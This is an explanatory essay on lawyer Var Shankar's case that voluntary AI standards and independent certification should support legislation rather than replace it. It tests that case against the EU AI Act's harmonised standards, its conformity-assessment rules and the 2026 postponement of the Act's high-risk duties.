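# Var Shankar on voluntary AI standards, conformity assessment and the EU AI Act

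## Who Var Shankar is, and what standards and certification are

Var Shankar is a lawyer and AI governance specialist who advises organisations on how to use AI within the law and accepted good practice. Shankar argues that voluntary standards, and certification by independent bodies, should help governments carry out AI legislation, not replace it. On this view, the democratic process decides what the rules should achieve, and standards and certifiers turn those aims into requirements that somebody can check on a particular AI system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is a large practical test of this idea because it relies on standards and outside checks to put many of its rules into practice.

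### Career

Shankar studied at Harvard Law School and practised at the New York office of Cravath, Swaine & Moore, on capital markets and banking matters, according to the World Economic Forum's *Var Shankar* page. Shankar moved into AI through government. In an interview, Armilla AI's *Decoding AI Ethics and Governance with Var Shankar* (2024), Shankar described joining the Exchange Lab, a British Columbia government unit for digital public services, and dealing there with privacy, security and rapid procurement during the Covid-19 response. Shankar was then invited to help develop an AI ethics course for Kaggle, an online platform for data scientists. Reading the technical literature on fairness as a lawyer, Shankar noticed that its methods need a lot of data, which companies often lack, and that the law restricts how companies may use the data they do have.

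Shankar then joined the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that gives its member organisations assessments and templates for governing AI and runs its own certification programme for AI systems. According to the April 2024 interview, this was two and a half years earlier, so around the autumn of 2021. Shankar started as director of policy. On 12 October 2023 the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced Shankar's appointment as executive director. Shankar succeeded Ashley Casovan, who had come from the Canadian government.

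That post lasted well under a year. The conference organiser GRC World Forums listed Shankar as Chief AI and Privacy Officer at Enzai for a session on 22 May 2024 and another that December. Enzai helps organisations keep track of their AI systems and comply with AI laws. Shankar later founded the Council on AI Governance, according to the OECD's *Var Shankar* profile. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, also includes Shankar in the AI, data and privacy group of its network of AI experts.

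The most recent profile, the World Economic Forum's *Var Shankar* entry from 2026, lists him as chair of the Council and a lecturer at the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University in Indiana. He teaches the same subject he writes about. The syllabus *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (2026), which names either Daniel Schiff or Shankar as instructor depending on the semester, requires students to form a view on whether companies' AI governance efforts advance society's objectives.

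### The texts

Most of the argument appears in one article, *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape*. In it, Shankar and Dawson (2024) addressed four common objections to AI standards and certification and advised policymakers on each. Philip Dawson is a lawyer and policy adviser. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, published the article, dated 30 January 2024 in a repost. The byline still lists Shankar as director of policy, although the text discusses a White House order of 30 October 2023, issued more than two weeks after the Institute announced the promotion.

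Shankar and Dawson both had a professional interest in the subject. In their article for the Observer Research Foundation, they praise the Institute's work on certification as an important step. They also name Armilla, which verifies AI systems and arranges warranties on them, among the innovative firms that make standards easier to apply. Dawson worked at Armilla by April 2024, but the byline doesn't mention the company. Shankar's later employer, Enzai, also sells compliance services. Shankar therefore has firsthand knowledge of certification and has earned a living in related work, which is a good reason to check claims about its benefits against evidence from people who don't sell it.

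The World Economic Forum's earlier article *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer* (2022) sets out the case for certification programmes, the tool in its title, more directly. The Forum's author page for Ashley Casovan, then the Institute's director, dates the article to 5 August 2022. The page for Shankar, the Institute's head of policy, also lists it, so the two wrote it together.

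Casovan and Shankar began with the difficulties lawmakers face. AI systems can be hard to interpret and can produce outcomes that nobody predicted. Legislatures have to reduce harm without stifling innovation, understand what AI does in countless settings, and cope with the "pacing problem", the tendency of a technology to move faster than the rules for it. They held that certification can help with all of this and should be a critical part of any regulatory approach to AI. Their argument depends largely on context, since a chatbot that enrols people in health insurance raises very different questions from a self-driving car, and a certifier looks at one system in one use.

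They set three conditions for a certification programme: subject-matter experts should develop it, independent third parties should deliver it, and it should leave a trail that others can audit. An organisation with a certified system could then prove to consumers, business partners and regulators that the system complies with the applicable regulations and standards and passes the relevant quality tests. They pointed to other fields where certification and similar "soft law" (rules and commitments without the force of legislation) had successfully supplemented statutes.

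The promise about regulators is the boldest part of this. A certificate can prove compliance with a law only if the certifier's requirements match the law's, and in August 2022 the EU had not yet passed the AI Act, so there was little to match. By April 2024 Shankar was making a more modest claim, telling Armilla AI that the Institute's tools, including its certification programme, reduce the friction of complying but not the need to comply. Shankar said that existing laws already apply to AI systems, with new AI statutes on top of them and soft law, including certification, on top of those.

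Groups wrote the other texts. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* came out on 2 April 2024, after two years of work. The Responsible AI Institute had set up the group with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a centre for technology and society at the University of Toronto. The paper's nineteen listed contributors include Shankar, Casovan and Dawson, along with academics, a telecoms company's staff and two people from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. They presented its views as the outcome of discussions and debates within the group, so readers can't tell which passages are Shankar's. The same is true of a roundtable summary by five contributors on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. Shankar also speaks directly, though off the cuff, in podcast interviews from Enzai.

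### Standards, conformity assessment, certification and accreditation

People often use these terms loosely, but Shankar's argument depends on distinguishing between them. The Certification Working Group defined most of the terms in an appendix.

A standard is a document setting out established practices that its drafters have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can make one compulsory. EU law also has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard, which is voluntary but gives those who follow it a legal presumption of conformity. Consensus and approval distinguish a standard from the many statements of principle that companies, ministries and charities have issued on their own. The group cited a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for "ethical AI" by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. A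 developer who picks one has no assurance that a government will accept it.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, service or system meets the requirements of a particular standard or regulation. Either the maker or an outsider can do the checking. Some respected documents are unsuitable for this purpose. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is guidance for organisations that want to manage risk. The working group complained that many people already use documents of this kind as if they were tests to pass. Guidance that readers are expected to adapt to their own case may leave out detail that an auditor would need, so a company can "meet" it without showing much.

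Certification is a narrower term than conformity assessment. It means that an independent body attests that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label. A company that assesses itself has done a conformity assessment but has not obtained certification. Shankar gave Armilla AI an example from the Institute, whose members can apply its assessment to an AI system internally, deal with the risks they find, and file the result. If the system will have a great many users, or is an early product whose maker wants to reassure investors, government or consumers, the company can instead bring in a third party to apply the assessment. The Institute wrote the assessment but does not act as that third party.

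Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. The working group named the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as bodies that grant it. A certifier typically needs accreditation before it can offer legitimate certificates, but much AI evaluation happens without it. The group worried about advisory firms in "ethical AI governance" that disclose little about how they reach their verdicts.

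Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, a use that Shankar and Dawson gave as a candidate for certification. A standards body writes a standard, which might require the bank to test the system for errors and for unequal treatment of applicants, and to keep records of the tests. An accreditation body then examines a certification firm and recognises it as competent to audit against that standard. The firm's auditors visit the bank, read the records, question the staff and check the system. If the bank meets the requirements, the firm issues a certificate, which the bank can show to customers or a regulator.

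Each organization in this chain does only part of the job. The standards body never sees the bank, and the accreditation body examines the auditors rather than the loans. If the standard contains a weak requirement, the certificate will mean little even if everyone involved is competent. The test for unequal treatment could also run into the obstacle Shankar met at Kaggle, since the bank may not have the applicant data the test needs or may not be free to use it.

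The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) has tested the chain with a real financial institution. Its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes a trial designed to learn how a coming international standard on AI management would affect AI developers, users and certifiers. Ernst & Young's Canadian firm acted as the certifier, and ATB Financial, based in Alberta, acted as the organisation seeking certification. The trial used a draft of the standard and the Responsible AI Institute's own criteria for certifying AI products. The Council also wanted to know how the draft related to the Canadian government's existing Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool. The trial shows that a certifier can work from a private body's criteria as well as from a standard that a recognised body has approved, so a buyer who sees a certification mark needs to ask whose requirements were used.

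### Management-system standards and product standards

The Canadian trial used two kinds of requirement. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, while product standards cover the properties of a particular product or system.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the main management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and award certificates. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies, but it came out only in 2025. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards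 Institution in January 2026, a little over two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's processes for managing AI, not the AI systems themselves. Our lender could hold one because it has a responsible manager, a risk register and a complaints procedure, even while its scoring system keeps rejecting good applicants. The certificate would make it more likely that somebody notices the problem, but it would not show that the scores are accurate or fair. The Certification Working Group found that people often mistake such certificates for product certificates, although certifiers work under separate rules for each: ISO/IEC 17021 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products.

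Product certification would address what a loan applicant cares about, but AI makes it difficult. Certifiers have a century of experience testing products that stay the same after the test. An AI system changes gradually from version to version, and the working group doubted whether a certifier could always reproduce a past one. Its behaviour can also drift as the data around it change. Many models give probabilities rather than the definite answers that suit a test, and a developer may have built the system on a ready-made model whose training only its maker can examine. For the near term, the group advised working around these problems with impact assessments, analysis of the developer's processes, and continued surveillance after the certificate is issued.

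Those are largely the techniques of management-system certification, so the group called for joint rules covering both the specific system in its intended use and the organisation that looks after it. The group also had a legal reason for this, because new AI laws may require certification of particular systems, especially in high-risk uses, and it thought it unclear whether a management-system certificate would satisfy them. If it does not, a lender that holds only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will still need a separate assessment of the scoring system.

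## The case for using standards and certification to support legislation

Shankar argues that principles such as explainability are too general for anyone to check, so somebody has to turn them into specific requirements. Certifiers can then test a particular system, in a particular use, against those requirements. Elected lawmakers should set the aims behind the requirements, and certifiers will invest in the work only if they expect customers. Shankar therefore recommends that governments legislate, refer to standards in their laws and purchasing rules, and pay for research into measuring what AI systems do.

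This argument combines points from several texts. The steps about requirements and certification come from Shankar and Dawson's Observer Research Foundation article, where they also say that AI legislation should emerge from the democratic process. The Certification Working Group explains why standards bodies shouldn't settle the aims themselves, and also makes the claim about investment. In *Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a set of slides for the American nuclear regulator, Shankar (2023) publicly summarised a draft of the group's paper, including its points about unclear objectives and weak demand.

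### From principles to requirements

The slides show how the Responsible AI Institute made this translation. Its framework has two items under "explainable and interpretable", communication about the outcome and notification, and an auditor visiting a bank can look for both. But these items are narrower than the principle. Depending on their detailed wording, a letter telling an applicant that software had declined the loan might satisfy both while explaining very little.

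Some well-known documents are too loose to audit against. Shankar's slides listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one of two leading "auditable" voluntary standards, but the working group, to which Shankar contributed, later objected to using such guidance as a test. As an example, the group cited the framework's provision that a system's potential benefits be "examined and documented", which almost any memo would satisfy.

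Fairness is harder to specify, because drafters have to choose between values. Suppose that 80 of every 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of every 100 in another. A scoring system that judged every applicant correctly would approve 80 and 60, so the groups would have unequal approval rates. To approve 70 per 100 in each group, a bank would have to refuse ten people in the first who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would default. Anyone drafting a standard for fair lending has to choose between these results or decide how large a gap to allow, and they can't settle that by testing.

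Drafters often avoid deciding how much risk is too much by specifying only how to measure it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, accepted in *Role of Standards* (2024), part of its report on AI accountability, that such standards age well. But it warned against assuming that a company that follows one has reduced its risks to an acceptable level, and said that separate laws or regulations have to set the norms. The working group criticized some early drafts of AI standards for deliberately leaving open what "responsible" development means, and others for defining it in great detail that might not match what governments or the public want.

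Shankar and Dawson concede much of this. They end their article by saying that relying on soft law doesn't spare AI experts from ranking their objectives and making hard choices. Standards can make record-keeping, test methods and customer notices specific enough to check, but they can specify an acceptable level of harm only after someone with the authority to decide has set it, so it matters a good deal who that is.

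### Checking one system in one use

Shankar and Dawson name three uses of AI where certifiers could verify claims about a system: hiring, consumer lending, and screening for skin disease by smartphone. The nuclear slides describe the skin example in more detail. The Institute took its general framework and added guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and a group of dermatologists' guidelines on diagnosis from images. It was working out the requirements with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, and with IBM and others. Shankar thought this work was needed because an organisation's maturity in managing AI is "necessary but not sufficient".

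The Responsible AI Institute had described the procedure in *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot with Standards Council of Canada*. Its staff first list the harms a use could cause, then adapt a baseline assessment to those harms and the relevant laws, and write a guide for auditors. An accredited outside auditor does the audit. Shankar's slides reserved this procedure for high-risk systems. A company could assess a low-risk system itself, and a second party would review the company's assessment of a medium-risk system in a workshop.

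The technical obstacles the working group lists, which include changing versions, shifting data and probabilistic outputs, would hinder this plan to different degrees. Probabilistic outputs are probably the easiest to handle. If a skin-cancer app catches 90 of 100 melanomas in a test, a certifier can use ordinary statistics to estimate that its true detection rate is between about 83% and 94%. The certifier can report that range, and a standard can set a minimum for it.

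The range holds only for patients and photographs like those in the test, and only for the version that the certifier tested. New phone cameras, a different mix of skin tones or an update to the model could all make it wrong. The group also noted that a system's users can change the data it learns from, and that attackers can do so on purpose. For updates, the group pointed to FDA recommendations on "predetermined change control plans", in which a device's maker sets out in advance what it intends to change and how it will check the result. These plans help with planned changes, but much less with a change in the patients.

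The skin app's maker may have built it on another company's model, running on a third company's servers. The group also found no agreed account of which company in such a chain has to answer an auditor's questions. It wanted governments to bring the parties together to write one, as NIST did for cloud computing. In 2011, NIST published definitions and a reference model that buyers and suppliers could use to divide up their responsibilities.

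The group's interim remedies were process checks and continued surveillance. It was encouraged by IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, which it credited with a long record of good results through structured risk assessment, even where engineers can't list every possible fault. These remedies are sensible, but a certificate based on them tells a buyer only that the developer looked for problems and that somebody is still looking. That is weaker evidence than the app's error rate measured on the patients it will be used on. The group expected the first widely used AI certificates to be incomplete.

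### Who decides the objectives

The working group argued that governments have to say what certification is for, because they are the only participants with the backing of the democratic process. Without that direction, standards drafters will either overreach by deciding social aims themselves or leave too much to each company. Certifiers then won't know what to look for, and buyers won't be able to compare certificates.

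Shankar and Dawson report that "some commentators", whom they do not name, object that standards and certification distract policymakers from making robust laws. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, took a related position in comments to NTIA. It said that regulators should not rely on accountability mechanisms alone, and that systemic regulation, including bans on technologies too risky to deploy, is also crucial.

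Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, described how the distraction could work, with companies adopting voluntary measures partly to head off government rules they would like less, then following those measures unevenly. Meta disclosed the training data for its first Llama model in the model card, a document describing a model's development and limits, but had not done so for the second. Gupta concluded that AI needs standards with the force of law, but he also gave cases in which voluntary practice led to legislation. For example, social media companies voluntarily set up complaint procedures, and the EU and India later made them compulsory.

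Shankar and Dawson reply that policymakers should use standards and certification to support legislation, not replace it. Lawmakers can use them to apply a general objective to a specific use of AI, to involve practitioners, auditors and civil society groups in compliance, and to provide existing definitions, benchmarks and marks for the text of a law. They cite Peter Cihon's point that certification can cover both voluntary ethical commitments and compulsory checks of compliance with regulation.

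This is a persuasive account of how the two could fit together, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the critics are predicting what policymakers will do and Shankar and Dawson are advising them what to do. A legislature that finds a voluntary scheme already running may well take the advice, or it may decide that the problem can wait.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue instead that private, voluntary standards are the best practicable way to govern AI, and that government should act mainly as a facilitator and a backstop. They call this a "second-best" argument because ideal regulation would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but no real institution is all of these. The fair comparison, in their view, is between actual standards and actual regulators. They argue that regulators can't match the private sector's expertise or salaries,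 and that a mistaken rule binds everybody until regulators change it. EU lawmakers, for example, had drafted the AI Act around systems built for a single use, and had to rework it when ChatGPT became popular. Competing standards let users correct such mistakes, as when they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth to connect devices to a local network.

Their claim about speed is weaker than it looks. According to NTIA, ISO and IEC usually take about three years to publish a standard after it is first proposed, which is roughly how long the EU took to pass the AI Act. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of government to seem legitimate, but they also warn against hurrying. In the 1980s governments backed an elaborate set of networking standards that ISO had planned in advance, and it lost to the simpler internet protocols that engineers had already shown to work.

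They also concede that firms may not adopt standards against algorithmic bias, because these cost money and may not bring any in, and that benchmarks for bias contain value judgements about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They argue that fear of new regulation and public anger will push firms to adopt the standards, and that lenders and employers must obey discrimination law in any case. Much of the pressure on firms therefore comes from existing or possible laws. They trust open standards bodies to give different interests a proper hearing on the value judgements. But they acknowledge that under the usual definition of consensus, a body where civil society groups made up 15% of the participants could approve a standard that most of those groups opposed.

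The disagreement with Shankar is smaller than the titles suggest. Both sides would leave test methods to people who understand the technology, and Mueller and Yoo make a strong case for that. The two sides differ over who should decide, for example, how large a gap between two groups of loan applicants is tolerable. The working group has the better argument on this point, because the applicants can vote for a legislature but not in a standards committee.

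### General standards beside sector rules

Finance shows how the layers might work together, because bank regulators had detailed rules long before anyone wrote an AI standard. *Canada and the UK compare AI governance efforts*, a summary by Casovan, Lo and colleagues that OECD.AI published in July 2023, reports on a roundtable of British and Canadian regulators, standards bodies, companies and researchers. The Responsible AI Institute convened the roundtable, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority hosted it. Shankar was one of the summary's five contributors.

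The participants saw general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as a complement to financial regulation. A bank could use the general standard to organise its management of AI and add material specific to lending, but a certificate would not excuse it from its own sector's requirements. In Canada, for example, the banking supervisor was preparing guidance on model risk that would cover data governance and the robustness of models. The participants left open how financial rules focused on stability and consumer protection should fit with general rules for AI, and said the debate had just begun.

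The participants expected industry standards to shape "both principles and practice". This complicates the argument that lawmakers set the aims and standards carry them out, because it gives standards bodies some influence over the aims. Their view that laws, sector rules and standards need not come in a fixed order also complicates the argument. If a standard comes first, its drafters will have made some of the choices before the legislature considers them.

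Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*. The roundtable's participants had wanted to keep supporting the bill, and the Responsible AI Institute's *Canada’s Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act* records that the Institute had publicly backed the government's work on it. Nothing suggests that standards caused the failure, but Canada had run a certification pilot and was left without the AI statute that certification was supposed to support. A Canadian bank now has its sector's rules and voluntary standards, but no general AI law.

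### Demand, and who benefits from it

AI certification requires a standard, a certifier with trained auditors, and companies with orderly records. The working group argued that all of these cost money before they bring in revenue, and that nobody will invest without a reasonable prospect of demand. It wanted governments to require certification for high-risk uses and to favour certified systems when they buy AI. It thought even informal notice of a requirement a year or two away would help, if the notice came from a large enough agency. Shankar and Dawson likewise recommend writing standards into procurement documents.

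Demand can also come from private buyers and insurers. The group cited Munich Re, which insures businesses against some kinds of AI underperformance, and Armilla, which offers reinsurer-backed warranties on AI models. An insurer that pays out when a model fails has a good reason to examine it closely. A certifier's incentives are less reliable, because the company it examines normally pays the fee. A supplier that needs a mark to win a government contract will look for the cheapest one the government accepts, so procurement creates demand for rigorous certificates only if the government specifies which certificates qualify.

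The people making this recommendation stood to gain from it. The Responsible AI Institute had built its certification programme with help from 18 corporate members, according to ION Analytics' *First independent certification of responsible AI launches*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, another founder of the working group, had announced a partnership to create a global certification mark. Dawson's employer, Armilla, sold third-party warranties, which the group called a "powerful complement to certifications" in its paper. Ernst & Young, the certifier in the Canadian pilot, had two people in the group.

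These interests are a reason to be cautious about how much good certification would do, and about the advice that governments should create a market for it. The group did, however, publish findings that were awkward for its own trade, such as how little some advisory firms disclose about their methods. Its interests also don't make the premise about investment false, since that premise is ordinary economics. NTIA, which didn't sell certification, also asked whether future standards would support enough auditors and certifiers. Consumer Reports wanted developers of high-risk AI to submit to rigorous independent testing.

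Demand won't produce a good test if nobody knows how to measure what it should test, so Shankar and Dawson want governments to fund research on assessing the effects and risks of AI, above all for the most advanced systems. The working group adds that independent researchers need access to confidential data and methods. Face recognition is a good precedent. NIST has tested companies' systems since 2002 and published the results, and NTIA credits the tests with showing that many of the algorithms differ in accuracy by race and gender.

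## How certification fits the EU AI Act

In an Observer Research Foundation article that discusses the AI Act as a proposal, Shankar and Dawson wrote that the Act relies heavily on technical standards, conformity assessments and certifications. The Certification Working Group wrote that the Act depends on a well-developed certification ecosystem, and wondered whether the market would be ready when the rules required certification. They were right about standards and conformity assessment but overstated the role of certification, because the Act leaves most of the checking to the companies that build the systems.

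Neither text discusses the presumption of conformity, which gives standards their weight in EU law. Shankar did discuss the Act's standards on Enzai's *AI Governance Podcast*, in an episode that Enzai recorded as the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. The guest was Kai Zenner, who ran the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and had worked closely on drafting the Act. Enzai's summary lists the plans for CEN-CENELEC's standards as a topic, but doesn't attribute a view on them to either speaker.

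### How a standard gains legal effect

For decades, EU product legislation has contained only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission traced this method to the "New Approach" of 1985. The AI Act's requirements are very general. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an engineer can't test for without a method and a threshold.

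The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and AI providers' quality-management systems. The two organisations gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and can point out problems, but don't draft the standards. When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies vote on it, and CEN-CENELEC publishes the resulting standard.

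The standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has compared it with the Act and, if satisfied, published a reference to it in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which of the Act's requirements. After publication, a system built to the standard is legally presumed to meet those requirements. The Commission describes this presumption as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system does not comply.

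Suppose a cited standard on accuracy explains how to test a hiring tool, and the tool's maker follows it. A regulator who suspects that the tool misjudges foreign qualifications can still investigate, but has to prove that the tool breaks the Act even though it passed the tests. The presumption of conformity wouldn't help the maker with a complaint about human oversight, because the accuracy standard doesn't cover oversight.

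Harmonised standards remain voluntary. A provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) can use its own methods or an international standard instead. It must then explain in its technical documentation how these satisfy the Act, without the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards carry. If the standards bodies don't produce harmonised standards, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

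The presumption could also apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but the Commission had not requested any standards for them as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but this doesn't give them the presumption. The Act also doesn't require a conformity assessment of the models themselves. Certification therefore has no formal role for the most advanced models, where Shankar and Dawson saw the greatest need for research on measurement.

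### Who does the checking

Article 43 of the Act sets out who assesses a high-risk system. In seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The Act calls this procedure internal control. The provider checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

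Biometrics is the exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the kinds of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess. Only three entries come from Annex III: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider of one of these systems can still choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. It must go to a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them.

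A similar rule applies to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

In Shankar's texts, standards and certification work together, with certifiers checking what the standards require. In these parts of the Act, however, a complete set of standards is a reason not to require an outside check. Compulsory third-party assessment in biometrics could therefore decrease as JTC 21 finishes its work.

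The 2026 amendment also changed who chooses the assessor in some cases. If a provider builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission appoints a notified body to carry it out, and the provider pays. This addresses part of the incentive problem in certification, because the provider can't pick a lenient assessor. Most providers who need a notified body will still choose their own.

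### Hiring, lending and skin disease

Shankar and Dawson's three examples of uses suited to certification fall under different parts of these rules. Two of them, employment and credit assessment, are Annex III uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants therefore does its own assessment of the tool, and an employer who buys it relies on the maker's declaration. A few tools in Annex III areas aren't classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files. This exemption doesn't cover ranking tools, because they profile people. National authorities can demand the maker's documentation and impose fines, but they don't approve the tool in advance.

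A system that scores consumers for loans goes through the same internal control. A bank that builds its own system is the provider and does the assessment itself. If the bank buys the system, the vendor does the assessment, and the bank has to consider separately how its use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Banks that comply with EU financial law on internal governance also satisfy most of the Act's quality-management duty.

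The Act also eases the legal obstacle to bias testing that Shankar noticed while working on the Kaggle course. Under the new Article 4a, both the provider and the bank using the system may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A bank that never collected such data would still lack it.

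The skin-disease app is different because it is a medical device. EU device law sorts products by risk, and software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that requires assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. That requirement also puts the app in the AI Act's high-risk category. The notified body then examines the app and the maker's quality-management system against both laws in one procedure. An app that only reminded people to check their moles would probably not need a notified body and so would not be high-risk by this route.

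Bodies that already assess medical devices can also assess them against the AI Act's requirements if the authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. The EU's amendment to the Act gives these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act itself, about six months before the high-risk duties for such products begin.

If the app is built on another company's model, the Act now partly settles who must answer an auditor's questions, which the working group had found unclear. The supplier and the app's maker must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply, and the amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The two companies still have to work out the details, so the rule falls short of the common reference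 model the group wanted.

Of the three examples, only the medical device must be independently assessed, and device law already required that. The AI Act adds AI requirements to that assessment, but it doesn't require outside assessment of the hiring or lending systems.

### Should more systems have an independent assessment?

In 2022, Casovan and Shankar held that independent third parties must deliver any certification programme. By that standard, the checks on hiring and lending tools do not count as certification.

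There is a good case for outside assessment as well. A rejected loan applicant can't inspect the scoring system or its documentation, and the provider has a commercial reason to interpret a word like "appropriate" generously. Regulators will often learn of a problem only after the system has turned many people down. An outside assessor could find some problems before the system goes on sale, when they are cheaper to fix and nobody has lost a job or a loan.

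The main argument against compulsory third-party assessment is practical. One reason the European Union gave for amending the Act was that national authorities and assessment arrangements were being set up slowly. If every hiring and lending tool needed assessment by a notified body in 2027, many would have to wait, and without finished standards the assessors would be interpreting the same vague provisions as the companies. Compulsory assessment could also favour large providers, who can afford the fees and withstand the delay.

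Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission later extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, taking account of how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It would make sense to start with uses where regulators find providers' own assessments unreliable, so regulators would have to inspect enough of those assessments to judge. Until the Commission does this, a provider can buy voluntary certification of the kind Shankar promotes, which may reassure an employer or a bank but doesn't replace the assessment the Act requires.

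### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the presumption

An international standard gives the presumption of conformity only if CEN-CENELEC adopts it as a European standard and the European Commission cites it. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit, but it concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality-management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

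Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must set objectives for its use of AI and manage the risks to those objectives. It must also assess how its AI systems affect people, but it has a lot of freedom in deciding what to do about the results. The EU AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the company's objectives are. A lender could run an orderly ISO/IEC 42001 system while focusing mainly on the money it lost on bad loans.

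The new standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality-management systems of organisations that provide AI, in any sector, and as one part of a larger set of standards. EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for those procedures, but this presumption doesn't cover the accuracy of a particular system or the quality of its training data. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a provider doesn't need a certificate to benefit from it.

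A management-system certificate alone doesn't satisfy the AI Act, a point the working group had left open. But the Act follows the group's idea of joint certification in one respect, because a conformity assessment covers both the provider's quality-management system and the system it wants to sell. For the skin app, a notified body assesses both, which is very close to what the group proposed. For the hiring tool, the provider assesses both itself, so the assessment covers what joint certification would but isn't independent.

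The 2026 amendment extends the joint approach slightly. It confirms that a device maker can include the AI Act's quality-management requirements in the system it already runs under device law. It also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and the product-safety laws together.

The group's warning about the misuse of guidance applies only partly here, because ISO/IEC 42001, unlike NIST's framework, contains requirements that an auditor can check. Those requirements are not the ones in the AI Act, however, so a company is wrong to present its certificate as proof of compliance with the Act. Certification may still save work, because many of the same records will be useful for complying with the Act.

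### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. CEN-CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to be published. The formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and by 30 July CEN-CENELEC had announced its publication. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A European Parliament Research briefing, last updated on 21 October, mistakenly gives the month of that citation as the month of publication. It describes the other standards as still in development.

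By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The rules for Annex III uses, including hiring and lending, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as the skin app, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

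Sources differ on when the EU adopted it. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026. The European Union's official text, which is the better authority, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July.

According to the regulation, the postponement was due partly to the late standards and partly to the slow creation of national authorities. Parliament and the Council had decided what the Act should achieve, as Shankar thinks legislatures should, but people applying for jobs and loans still have to wait another 16 months for its protection. EU lawmakers did legislate, so the distraction that Shankar and Dawson's critics feared didn't happen, but the late standards helped delay part of the law.

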